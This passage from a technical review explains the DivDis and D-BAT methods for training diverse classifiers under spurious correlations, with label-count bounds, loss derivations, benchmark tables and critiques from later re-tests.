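For random querying, Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the number of labels. Let N be the number of heads and Δ the gap in error rate on the target data between the best head and the second best. To pick the best head with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

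m = 2 · log(2N/δ) / Δ²

labels, where log is the natural logarithm.

The proof starts from the fact that the best head will have the lowest measured error rate if every head's measured rate is within Δ/2 of its true one. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of random samples, the chance that a given head's measurement is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2·exp(−mΔ²/2). With N heads, the chance that at least one measurement is off by more than Δ/2 is at most 2N·exp(−mΔ²/2). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for m gives the formula.

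With two heads, a δ of 0.05 and a gap of 0.4, m = 2 × log(80) / 0.16 ≈ 54.8, so 55 labels are enough. The gap matters far more than the number of heads. With 20 heads and the same gap, the bound rises only to 84 labels, but with two heads and a gap of 0.1 it rises to 877.

This bound covers the worst case, and easy cases need far fewer labels. Suppose one head is always right and the other is wrong on 40% of target images. A single label from that 40% identifies the right head. The chance that six random images all miss that 40% is 0.6⁶, or about 4.7%, so six labels are enough for the 95% confidence that the bound guarantees with 55.

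Active querying needs fewer labels because it chooses an image on which the heads differ. With two heads and two possible labels, exactly one head must be right about that image, so one correct label can decide between them. On the joined images of digits and vehicles, one active query was enough to find the better head, while random querying needed about 32.

A single label is enough only if it is correct and the better head is right about that image. If a person mislabels one image in ten, choosing by one label gives the wrong head 10% of the time. Choosing by the majority of three labels would give the wrong head 2.8% of the time, if the mistakes are independent and the better head is right about all three images. Heads trained on realistic images are far from perfect, which is a good reason to ask for sixteen labels instead of one.

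The "human" labels in these experiments came from the data sets. Lee and colleagues withheld them in the first stage and revealed them in the second, so no person answered a query. The results therefore show how many correct answers DivDis needs, but not how often people would answer correctly. The tests also used only questions with clear answers. For example, a bird pasted onto a lake has a known species whatever the background.

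### Results when the correlation is complete

The table shows worst-group accuracy, in percent, on the completely correlated test sets. Group DRO, which Sagawa and colleagues tested when they introduced Waterbirds, puts extra weight on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

| Test set (spurious feature) | Ordinary training | Group DRO | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC | 7.0 | 47.1 | 82.4 |
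| CelebA-CC, open mouth (lipstick) | 57.0 | 59.3 | 85.6 |
| CelebA-CC, attractive (smiling) | 41.1 | 61.3 | 68.5 |
| CelebA-CC, wavy hair (high cheekbones) | 71.9 | 83.7 | 67.1 |
| CelebA-CC, heavy make-up (big lips) | 23.0 | 21.7 | 73.5 |
| MultiNLI-CC (negation words) | 22.8 | 39.8 | 71.5 |

Random guessing would score 50% on each image set and 33.3% on MultiNLI-CC, which has three labels. On Waterbirds-CC, ordinary training does far worse than guessing on the worst group, as expected from a network that looks at the background. Group DRO scores close to random guessing because the training data contains no exceptions to the correlation for it to reweight. The comparison is a little unfair to Group DRO, which wasn't designed for complete correlation and doesn't use unlabelled target data.

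The exception is wavy hair, on which DivDis did worse than ordinary training. An ordinary network already reached 71.9%, so it was presumably relying mostly on hair. Training two heads to predict independently may have moved the good one away from a concept it would have learned anyway.

A comparison with ensembles shows that DivDis depends on training heads that differ, because labels are of little use when both candidates have learned nearly the same thing. Two networks trained separately on Waterbirds-CC reached a worst-group accuracy of 34.8%. Using target labels to choose between them raised this to 36.0%, while DivDis reached 82.4% with the same kind of selection.

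Lee and colleagues also compared DivDis with two methods that use target labels for further training. One adds the labelled images to the source data. The other, deep feature reweighting, trains a network as usual and then retrains only its last layer on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis with 4 target labels did better than either method with 128. However, DivDis had also used many unlabelled target images, which the other two methods had not. The result shows that unlabelled images can replace many labels, which is useful where images are easier to get than expert judgements.

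On the joined images of digits and vehicles, when the two were perfectly correlated in the source data, existing methods did no better than the 50% expected from guessing, while DivDis reached more than 75%. The difference shrank as more mismatched pairs were added to the source data, because the labels then matched the vehicle more often than the digit.

### Four features and too few heads

Two heads suit a data set with two known concepts, but the number of concepts in real data is rarely known. A test with four features gives some idea of what happens when the number of heads is wrong. Each input is a two-by-two collage of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a house number from SVHN, a garment from Fashion-MNIST and a vehicle or other object from CIFAR. All four images predict the label perfectly in the source data but vary independently in the target data. The researchers scored each feature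 by the accuracy of the head that predicted it best.

| | Digit | House number | Garment | CIFAR object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads | 98.1 | 66.5 | 62.5 | 51.5 |
| Four heads | 99.4 | 75.1 | 66.1 | 53.4 |
| Upper bound | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

With two heads, one clearly learned the digit, matching it on 98.1% of inputs. That head can match an unrelated feature on only about half of the inputs, so the scores for the house number and the garment must both come from the other head, which seems to have learned a blend of those two features. If someone had meant the house number, a few labels would correctly select this second head, but it would still be wrong on a third of new collages.

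Four heads did better on every feature, but their score on the CIFAR object remained barely above chance. They found the digit almost perfectly and did worse as the features became harder, so simplicity bias has not gone away. The images in this collage are only eight pixels by eight, but making them larger did not help with the CIFAR object, on which four heads then scored 52.7%.

An earlier method by Damien Teney and colleagues penalises pairs of models for responding to the same parts of the input. With 16 separate models, it did better than four DivDis heads on the CIFAR object, at 58.4%, and slightly worse on the other three features. With up to 96 models, it did better than DivDis overall on the small collages. On the larger collages, it found only the digit in the published setting of the comparison. DivDis needs less compute because it doesn't train a complete model for each hypothesis,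 but a head that has learned a mixture of two concepts is a poor option for someone who has to choose between them.

### Medical images

The medical tests use naturally occurring correlations. In the chest X-rays of collapsed lungs, the spurious feature is the drain that treated patients already have. Lee and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random X-ray with the disease above a random one without it.

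| | Accuracy | AUC, patients with a drain | AUC, patients without a drain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.883 | 0.904 | 0.717 |
| DivDis | 0.934 | 0.902 | 0.737 |

The changes are consistent with the chosen head relying less on drains, but DivDis closed only about a tenth of the gap between the two groups of patients. Untreated cases may be harder to see, in which case some of the gap would remain for any classifier.

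Choosing the unlabelled X-rays also required prior knowledge. The researchers sampled them so that images with and without a drain were equally common, which was possible only because others had already discovered the problem with drains. The method is partly supposed to reveal such features to people who do not know about them, but a hospital that had never noticed the drains could not have built this set.

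Camelyon17, for which nobody has a list of spurious features, comes closer to that situation. DivDis reached 90.4% ± 1.8 accuracy on images from the new hospital. The best of five other methods that also use unlabelled target images, NoisyStudent, reached 86.7% ± 1.7, and the other four scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. This is a good practical result, with more than a million images in all. The error ranges for DivDis and NoisyStudent nearly touch, so the size of DivDis's advantage is less certain than its direction.

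### When the source data contain exceptions

DivDis faces stronger rival methods on the standard versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, because these contain a few source images that break the correlation. One such method, Just Train Twice (JTT), trains a network once, finds the source images it misclassifies, and trains a second network with extra weight on them. Many of these images will be ones that break the correlation, such as photos of blond men.

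How the methods compare depends on how researchers tune settings such as λ₁ and λ₂. They train many versions and keep the one that scores best on held-out target data. Ranking the versions by average accuracy requires only ordinary labels, but ranking them by worst-group accuracy also requires group labels, which record the spurious feature for every held-out image.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, tuned with group labels | Waterbirds, tuned without | CelebA, tuned with group labels | CelebA, tuned without |
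|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 62.5% | 81.1% | 40.6% |
| DivDis | 85.6% | 81.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |

On CelebA, with group labels available, DivDis scored 55.0% against 81.1% for JTT and came last of the four methods that Lee and colleagues compared. JTT can give more weight to the blond men in the source data, and DivDis has no term that does this. Without group labels, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis came first, but only because the other methods did poorly, since 55.0% is only a little better than guessing. DivDis is clearly the better choice when people don't know the spurious feature or when the source data contain no exceptions to it. When both the exceptions and the group labels are available, a method that uses them is probably better.

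DivDis still needs tuning. On the standard Waterbirds set, Lee and colleagues tried 25 combinations of the two weights, and worst-group accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 85.6%. The combination with the highest accuracy on held-out source data had a worst-group accuracy of 84.7%, so they concluded that labelled source data are enough for choosing the weights. That may not hold when the correlation is complete. The source data in this test include 240 birds on the "wrong" background, which a classifier that ignores the bird misclassifies, but Waterbirds-CC has no such images. Daniels and colleagues also object that DivDis offers no principled criterion for choosing its settings or deciding when to stop training.

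## D-BAT: a second model trained to contradict the first

Lee and colleagues decided against rewarding two heads for every disagreement. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues at EPFL worked on the same problem in parallel and made the opposite choice. In *Agree to Disagree* (2022), they train one network in the ordinary way, then train a second to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled data. They named the method D-BAT, for Diversity-By-disAgreement Training, and presented it at ICLR in 2023, which listed the paper among its top 5%.

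### From an unknown error to a second model

Suppose that an ordinary network, h₁, has learned to tell cows from camels by the ground. Its error rate on new photographs is unknown because the photographs are unlabeled. The derivation of D-BAT replaces this error with a quantity that requires no labels for them.

It assumes that some function h\* is right on both the old data and the new. The error rate of h₁ on the target data is then the share of them on which it differs from h\*. Nobody knows h\*, but it must be training-consistent, so h₁ cannot differ from it more than from the training-consistent function that is furthest away. If D(h₁, h) is the share of target data on which h₁ and h differ, then

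D(h₁, h\*) ≤ max D(h₁, h),

where the maximum runs over all training-consistent h. A second network, h₂, that fits the source labels and otherwise differs from h₁ as much as possible approximates this maximum.

Of the earlier 100 photographs, 25 show a cow on sand or a camel on grass. If every candidate must label the familiar combinations as it did in training, it can disagree with the ground classifier only on these 25 unfamiliar ones. The animal classifier disagrees on all 25, so the maximum disagreement is 25%, which is also the ground classifier's true error rate.

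Researchers who study how models transfer between kinds of data had long used a similar worst case, called discrepancy, taken over all functions. Taking it over only training-consistent functions gives a tighter bound.

The argument shows that h₂ is far from h₁, but not that h₂ is right. If animal and ground are the only concepts, the function furthest from one is the other. With a third feature, such as the time of day, the furthest function might mix animal and time in a way that matches no human concept.

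### The penalty on agreement

The second network minimises its ordinary loss on the source data plus α times a penalty averaged over the target data. For two labels, 0 and 1, the penalty on one image is

A = −log(p₁(0)p₂(1) + p₁(1)p₂(0)),

where p₁(0) is the probability that the first network gives to label 0, and so on. The sum in brackets is the chance that the two networks would give different answers if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. For a photograph of a cow on sand that the first network labels "camel" with probability 0.9, the penalty works out as follows.

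| Second network | Chance of different answers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Camel" with probability 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 1.71 |
| Undecided | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 0.69 |
| "Cow" with probability 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 | 0.20 |

This penalty is still above zero for an undecided answer, so unlike the DivDis loss, it favours confident disagreement. If the first network is certain, the penalty is the ordinary training loss for the opposite label, and the second network trains as though every new photograph were labelled with the reverse of the first network's answer.

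Pagliardini and colleagues argue that mutual information, which DivDis minimises, is the wrong measure of diversity. They reused the DivDis problem with points in a square but placed the new points only in the two quarters that the source data leave empty. The horizontal and vertical boundaries disagree on every such point, so maximising disagreement finds the correct vertical line, while minimising mutual information finds a diagonal. This result depends on where they put the points. Lee and colleagues' target data covered all four quarters, where the two lines give independent answers. Benoit and colleagues later proved D-BAT correct on this problem when the two features always oppose each other.

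With more than two labels, D-BAT takes the class that one network predicts and groups all the others together. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, object that a network can make such a penalty tiny while still predicting the same class. Suppose there are 65 classes and the first network is certain of "chair". If the second gives "chair" a probability of 2% and spreads the rest evenly, each other class gets about 1.5%. "Chair" is still its top answer, but the penalty is only 0.02.

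Rosenfeld and Garg proposed a replacement loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that a network may fall short of the greatest possible disagreement even if it perfectly minimises this loss together with the usual training loss. They note that D-BAT's loss doesn't guarantee the greatest possible disagreement either, and propose a loss that does.

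### Why the networks train one after the other

The derivation also allows training both networks at once, as DivDis does with its heads. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this and found that training was unstable and tended to produce two fairly complicated decision boundaries, losing the simple one that ordinary training finds. Since nobody knows in advance which features are spurious, the simplest classifier may be the right one and is worth keeping.

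On the wavy hair test, where DivDis did worse than ordinary training, a sequential method would have kept the ordinary network as one of its two candidates.

D-BAT also trains complete networks instead of heads on a shared body. If simplicity bias has led a shared body to discard information about the animal and keep only the ground, no head can recover the animal. Training complete networks requires a full training run for each hypothesis. In larger ensembles, each new network must disagree with all the earlier ones, which is impossible when there are two labels and the earlier networks already disagree with each other. A third network then gets the lowest penalty by giving both labels equal probability.

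### A theorem for two features

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds a second feature in a small idealised case. Each input has two binary features, colour and shape. In the source data, colour, shape and label are always equal, with zeros and ones equally common. If the first model predicts from colour alone, the second will predict from shape alone.

| Colour | Shape | First model | Second model | What determines the second answer |
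|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | training labels |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | training labels |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | penalty |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | penalty |

The proof is to fill in the fourth column. The training labels determine the first two rows. In the other two, the penalty is zero only if the second model is certain of the opposite of the first model's answer. The completed column matches shape in every row.

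This requires unlabelled data in which the features do not always occur together, and the proof assumes that the data contains only the two mismatched combinations, in equal numbers. Real collections also contain combinations familiar from training, and on these the penalty conflicts with the training labels. Suppose that cows on grass make up half of the training photographs and 40% of the unlabelled ones, and that the second network cannot tell the two sets apart. If the first network is certain of "cow", the loss is lowest when the second gives "cow" a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.4α). At α = 0.1 that is 0.93, but at α = 2 it is 0.38, and the second network would misclassify its own training photographs of cows on grass. No training label conflicts with the penalty on cows on sand, so in principle a small α is enough to separate the concepts.

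### Results with images

The experiments use unlabelled data from either the same distribution as the test images, which is the easier setting, or a different distribution, which is the harder one. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, of the better of two networks.

| Test set | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled data like the test data | D-BAT, other unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
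| Colored-MNIST | 12.3 | 90.2 | 90.1 |
| MNIST with Fashion-MNIST | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| MNIST with CIFAR | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 | not tested |
| Office-Home | 50.4 | 51.1 | 51.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

In Colored-MNIST, every digit has its own colour in training and a random colour in the test. A model trained the ordinary way learned the colour and scored little better than the 10% expected from guessing. On the harder version, which has only five digits, ordinary training scored 27.1%. Office-Home has photographs and drawings of 65 kinds of everyday object, with no deliberately added spurious feature, and D-BAT made almost no difference on it. Ordinary training scored 51.7% in its harder setting.

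For the joined images of digits and vehicles, the harder setting replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled data with frogs, cats and other things. D-BAT then scored only eight points above guessing, probably because a frog gives a network no evidence for "car" or "truck". The second network can only use the digit to predict the first network's answer and contradict it, but the digit is the feature it is supposed to stop using.

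The most practically interesting result is on Camelyon17, where D-BAT gained almost 13 points with unlabelled images from the test hospital and 8.5 with images from another hospital. The best penalty weight α was only 10⁻⁶, the smallest value tried, which leaves some doubt about how much of the gain came from disagreement itself.

Pagliardini and colleagues chose between the two networks by their accuracy on labelled validation images. In the three datasets built from MNIST, the spurious feature was random in those images, so the labelled images provided the information missing from the source data. Someone has to supply those labels, and D-BAT has no procedure for choosing which images to label.

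### Disagreement as a measure of uncertainty

People can also use D-BAT without choosing between the two networks, by keeping both and averaging their probabilities. If one network gives "cow" 0.95 and the other gives it 0.05, the average is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1 bit, the highest possible. If both give 0.95, the uncertainty is 0.29 bits. A system could decline to answer when the uncertainty is high, without anyone having to specify what "cow" means.

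To test this, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five CIFAR-10 classes, using the other five as unlabelled data. They then showed the ensembles images from CIFAR-100, a related set with different classes. Ordinary ensembles often gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9, while most of the probabilities from D-BAT ensembles were below 0.7. Accuracy on the five training classes fell only from 92% to 91.2% with D-BAT.

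Rosenfeld and Garg turned the same idea into an estimate for a whole data set. They train a critic to agree with a classifier on source data and disagree with it on target data. The classifier's target error should then be at most

source error + disagreement on target data − disagreement on source data,

plus an allowance for sample size. This holds if the gap between the two disagreements is at least as large for the critic as for the true labels. One version of the bound held in 98.9% of their tests, though it fell to 75% for networks whose training had deliberately hidden the differences between source and target data. The bound is cautious, and in the tests without such training it was off by 15 percentage points on average.

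Results at a larger scale are mixed. Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, applied D-BAT's loss to the 1,000-class ImageNet dataset, training only the last two layers of five models at the same time. On slightly corrupted photographs, the five models gave 1.04 different answers per image on average, against 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble, so the loss had added no diversity. They then trained the models to disagree on hard training images instead. This improved detection of unfamiliar images, but in the version best at detecting corrupted images, the five models gave five different answers to nearly every image, and the ensemble classified only 1.0% of ordinary photographs correctly.

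Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, blur some of the training images and reward disagreement on those, so they need no separate unlabelled data. Using satellite photographs, they measured the chance that a network is more uncertain about an unfamiliar image than a familiar one. Disagreement on blurred images raised this chance from 95.1% to 97.1% with one type of network and from 91.3% to 92.1% with another.

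Blurring would not help much with choosing a concept, because a blurred image of a cow on grass still contains both the cow and the grass. But the models only have to differ on unfamiliar images for their disagreement to signal uncertainty.

### When new data are easy to recognise

If new data are easy to tell from old, the second network can use that difference instead of learning another feature. Pagliardini and colleagues describe this as the main limitation. If the 100 target photographs came from a different camera, the second network could classify by the ground and reverse its answers on the new camera's images. It would then contradict the first network on all 100, while the animal classifier would contradict the first on only 25. The reversing network would therefore have the lower penalty, though it would be right about only 25 photographs. A few labels would rule it out, but people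 would be left with the ground classifier they started with.

Large networks can find such shortcuts more easily. Pagliardini and colleagues give this as one reason their best α ranged from 1 in some experiments to 10⁻⁶ in others. The other reason is that when the unlabelled data resemble the training data, weighting disagreement heavily can make the second network misclassify images that the first gets right.

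They also tried making their own unlabelled data by altering training points until the two models disagreed. This worked for points on a plane but not for images, because a change too small to be meaningful can alter a deep network's prediction. Daniels and colleagues instead changed the loss so that ACE requires disagreement on only part of the new data.

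## Whether the intended concept is among those found

A person who labels a few photographs after training can choose only among the classifiers that training produced. If one classifies by the ground and the other by the time of day, neither will become an animal classifier, however many photographs the person labels. Benoit and colleagues, who presented their re-test of DivDis and D-BAT at ICLR in 2024, consider diversification the critical stage for this reason. In their experiments, an oracle with access to the true labels picks the best available hypothesis, so their accuracies are roughly the highest that anyone could achieve by choosing among the hypotheses.

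The labels may not show that the intended concept is missing, because DivDis keeps the head with the highest score, however low that score is. If neither of two heads has learned the concept, and each is right on about half of the images on which they differ, the better one will still get 9.6 out of 16 right on average, and DivDis will keep it. Requiring a minimum score of 14 would help. If the correct answers are as random as coin tosses, there is only a 0.4% chance that either head scores that high, so a person using this minimum would nearly always reject both. They would then have to retrain with different data or a different network, and the 16 labels give little indication of which to change.

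### Two lines in a square

Benoit and colleagues worked out when each method finds the intended concept in the problem with points in a square. The source data fill the upper left and lower right quarters, and the intended boundary is vertical. The researchers assume that ordinary training finds the horizontal boundary. To compare only the losses, they trained the DivDis hypotheses one after the other, as D-BAT does. They allowed only straight boundaries. The two labelled quarters touch at the centre, so every training-consistent boundary passes through it, at an angle from 0° (horizontal) to 90° (vertical).

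When the unlabelled points all lie in the other two quarters, the disagreement rate is 100%. D-BAT's loss then favours the vertical line and DivDis's loss favours a diagonal, as Pagliardini and colleagues had found. The diagonal is at 45°, so it contradicts the first rule on exactly half of the points.

Now spread the unlabelled points evenly over all four quarters, so that the disagreement rate is 50%. The vertical and horizontal rules are independent, and DivDis finds the vertical line. But half of the unlabelled points now look just like training points, and D-BAT penalises agreement on those too. The only straight boundary that contradicts the first rule everywhere is the same horizontal line with its labels swapped, which misclassifies the whole training set. D-BAT chooses it anyway, because a confident agreement has an infinite penalty that outweighs any training loss. (Real networks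 are never fully certain, so in practice this happens only if the penalty has a large enough weight.)

For rates in between, the angle β of the DivDis line follows from a short calculation. Let q be the disagreement rate and consider the upper half of the square, since the lower half mirrors it. The unlabelled points there fill the unfamiliar quarter, with area 1, and a strip of the familiar quarter, with area (1 − q)/q. The new line agrees with the horizontal rule on the whole strip and on a triangle of area ½ cot β in the unfamiliar quarter. Independence requires these two areas to make up half of the total area 1/q, so

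cot β = (2q − 1)/q.

The table gives the results, along with the share of the whole square that each rule labels correctly.

| Disagreement rate | Second rule, D-BAT | Correct | Second rule, DivDis | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | vertical | 100% | tilted at 45° | 75% |
| 75% | horizontal, reversed | 50% | tilted at 56° | 83% |
| 50% | horizontal, reversed | 50% | vertical | 100% |

In theory, D-BAT jumps to the reversed rule as soon as the rate falls below 100%. When Benoit and colleagues trained linear classifiers on sampled points, the boundary turned gradually instead. Small neural networks, which can learn curved boundaries, followed the same pattern.

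When D-BAT trains on evenly spread points, the person must choose between the horizontal rule and its reverse. Each is right on about half of the square, so more labels can't raise the accuracy of the choice above about 50%. When DivDis trains on the fully opposed points, the better candidate is the diagonal, which blends the two features and matches neither.

### The same change with images

Benoit and colleagues tested whether real networks behave this way, using the joined images of digits and vehicles. They varied the share of unlabelled images that paired digit and vehicle as in training, and tested on images where that share was half. D-BAT did best when the unlabelled pairs were always reversed and DivDis when they were balanced, as in the square. A method could lose up to 30 percentage points of accuracy away from its best mixture. Choosing the best penalty weight separately for each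 mixture did not remove the pattern.

The effect was much smaller on the CelebA-CC portraits, labelled by hair colour. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Disagreement rate in the unlabelled data | 100% | 50% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, trained in sequence | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Both methods are most accurate on the mixtures the theory predicts, but switching to the other method's best mixture lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points for D-BAT and 1.3 for DivDis. DivDis also matched D-BAT on the mixture that should favour D-BAT. The 30-point loss may therefore reflect joined images, in which one half is far easier to learn than the other, more than photographs in general. However, these are average accuracies, which can be high even when accuracy on blond men is very poor.

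Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the disagreement rate and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with the right rate. Both are hard to do when nobody has noticed the spurious feature. To measure how often animal and ground indicate different labels in unlabelled photographs, someone must already suspect that the ground matters. The rate in ordinary collections may also be well below 50%. It was 25% in the earlier example of 100 photographs, which is below the best rate for both methods.

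### Different without being right

Even with ideal unlabelled data, a set of hypotheses can be as varied as the losses require and still not contain a good one. Suppose seven hypotheses label four new photographs as follows.

| | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **True label** | cow | cow | camel | camel | |
| A | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| B | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
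| C | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| D | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| E | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| F | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |
| G | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |

Any two of the seven agree on at most two photographs, and none is right about more than half of them. Benoit and colleagues use a construction from the theory of error-correcting codes to prove that this can happen with 2n − 1 hypotheses and n images whenever n is a power of two. With 1,024 photographs, there can be 2,047 varied hypotheses, none of which does better than guessing.

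The theorem shows that such a set exists, but not that training would find it. These labellings are arbitrary, and gradient descent is unlikely to find most of them. To learn what kind of hypothesis DivDis and D-BAT find, Benoit and colleagues used a measure called the agreement score. They trained two networks on the same labelling from different random starting points and recorded how often their predictions agreed on unseen images. A high score means that the labelling fits how that kind of network tends to generalize.

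One test of this used CIFAR-10, with the ten classes divided into two groups of five and a second labelling that matched the groups perfectly in training. The intended labelling had an agreement score of 0.83, and random labels on the new images scored 0.63. The hypotheses from D-BAT and DivDis scored 0.82 and 0.81, which suggests they were patterns that networks learn easily, not arbitrary labellings. But they classified only 60.1% and 57.3% of test images correctly, where guessing gives 50%, so they were not the intended concept.

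Whether the intended concept was found on Waterbirds depended on pretraining. A pretrained network is first trained on another data set, in this case ImageNet.

| | Agreement score | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The intended labelling | 0.84 | 100% |
| D-BAT, no pretraining | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| D-BAT, pretrained | 0.86 | 59.1% |
| DivDis, no pretraining | 0.91 | 28.9% |
| DivDis, pretrained | 0.86 | 81.3% |

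The hypotheses were about equally natural for the network to learn in every case. Pretraining changed which natural hypotheses it found, and one was now much closer to "is a waterbird". ImageNet's labels include dozens of kinds of bird, so the people who wrote them had probably supplied much of the concept before DivDis started.

### Ten networks

Benoit and colleagues then ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The architectures were ResNet50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that treats an image as a sequence of patches. Two networks had no pretraining, and the other eight were pretrained on ImageNet, some with its labels and some by self-supervised methods such as MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO, which do not use labels. The table gives six of the ten combinations, with worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds-CC and average accuracy for Office-Home,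 both in percent.

| Network | Waterbirds-CC, ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home, ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, no pretraining | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 7.0 |
| ResNet50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 | 25.2 | 27.1 | 28.3 |
| ResNet50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
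| ViT-B/16, MAE | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 47.9 |
| ViT-B/16, DINO | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

The second-best network scored between 10 and 21 points lower than the best, depending on the method and data set. No network was best on both data sets. ImageNet accuracy did not predict which network would be best. The MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy of those tested but did not come first in any of the four comparisons.

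The Office-Home figures are weaker evidence against diversification than they seem, because ordinary training also dropped by almost 15 points between the best network and the second best. Most of the gap therefore comes from one network being better at recognising household objects. The Waterbirds-CC results are more informative. Three of the networks in the table scored between 30% and 36% with ordinary training but 70.5%, 49.4% and 22.7% with DivDis, so their earlier scores were no guide to how well DivDis would work.

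On Waterbirds-CC, three of the ten networks did better than guessing (50%) with D-BAT, and only one did with DivDis. Lee and colleagues reported 82.4% using the network that succeeded with DivDis. Benoit and colleagues got 70.5% from it, perhaps because they switched off DivDis's random alterations to the training images and used a different version of the data set.

### When the right network depends on the data

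Benoit and colleagues built a case in which the network that is better at finding human concepts changes with the unlabelled data, so people could not pick one network there and keep using it. They compared ResNet18, a smaller convolutional network, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network not designed specifically for images.

The intended labels again divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. The researchers also used two artificial labellings from an earlier search for patterns that networks learn easily, one that suits the MLP and one that suits ResNet18. For training, they kept only the roughly 12,000 images on which all three labellings agree. With ordinary training on these images, each network learns the artificial labelling that suits it. The unlabelled set had about 24,000 images and came in two versions. In one, the MLP's labelling was always wrong and ResNet18's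 was right half the time, and in the other this was reversed. The table shows D-BAT's test accuracy.

| Unlabelled data | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's labelling always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's labelling always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

The mechanism is the same as with the square. When a network's first hypothesis is wrong about every unlabelled image, a second hypothesis that always contradicts it gives the intended labels. When the first is right about half of the images, the second is right only about the other half, which is no better than guessing. The ranking reversed in the same way with ResNet18 and a vision transformer, though the transformer still reached 68.1% on the data meant to make it fail.

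Benoit and colleagues constructed this case deliberately and compare it to an adversarial attack, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen by accident. They tried it only with D-BAT. The high scores may not mean that a network learned the intended grouping, because the test images came from the same mixture as the unlabelled ones, and a network that had merely learned to reverse its first answers on such images would also do well. The low scores do show that one network can miss a concept that another finds from the same labels.

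### More hypotheses

If none of the hypotheses matches the intended concept, the obvious response is to train more. Benoit and colleagues used the second-best network for each method to test whether extra hypotheses would make up for a poor choice of network. The table shows the accuracy, in percent, of the best hypothesis in each set.

| | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 | 57.1 |
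| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4 | 51.7 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9 | 62.6 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9 | 54.6 | 53.6 | 53.1 |

On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's later networks each scored about 45%, so the second network remained the best. Increasing DivDis to as many as 64 heads made its best head worse. The researchers suspect this is because the loss averages over pairs of heads. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so two heads that have learned the same thing add almost nothing to the average, and training does little to separate them. Penalising the most similar pair instead might work better, but they did not try it. They also did not train 64 D-BAT networks, because of the compute required.

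Lee and colleagues seem to report the opposite. They conclude from their 20 straight-line heads in the square that enough heads can cover the near-optimal set. That is true of the square, where one angle determines the boundary. Twenty lines spaced evenly from 0° to 90° are less than 5° apart, so any intended line is within 2.4° of one of them, and the nearest head would mislabel at most about 2% of the square. A problem with three independent angles would need 8,000 (20³) heads for a similar spacing, and an image classifier can vary in far more than three ways.

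Their result on collages, where four heads did better than two, is harder to dismiss. But the collages had four separate features by design, whereas Waterbirds-CC has one intended concept and one known rival. Two good hypotheses would be enough for Waterbirds-CC, and a third is useful only if neither of the first two classifies by the bird.

Pagliardini and colleagues also found that larger D-BAT ensembles classified more accurately on Office-Home and the standard version of Waterbirds. In these tests they averaged the predictions of all the networks, which can cancel out individual mistakes even when no single network improves. Averaging helps ordinary ensembles too. With two networks on Office-Home, it raised accuracy from 50.4% to 52.0% for ordinary training and from 51.1% to 52.7% for D-BAT. Averaging can lower accuracy when one network has the right concept and the other doesn't. On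 Camelyon17, the better D-BAT network scored 93.1% alone, and the average of the two scored 91.9%.

The three findings are compatible because they concern different questions. Adding heads covers a small space more finely, and averaging over more networks gives a steadier result. Neither helps a person who must pick one hypothesis from a network that repeatedly fails to find the intended feature.

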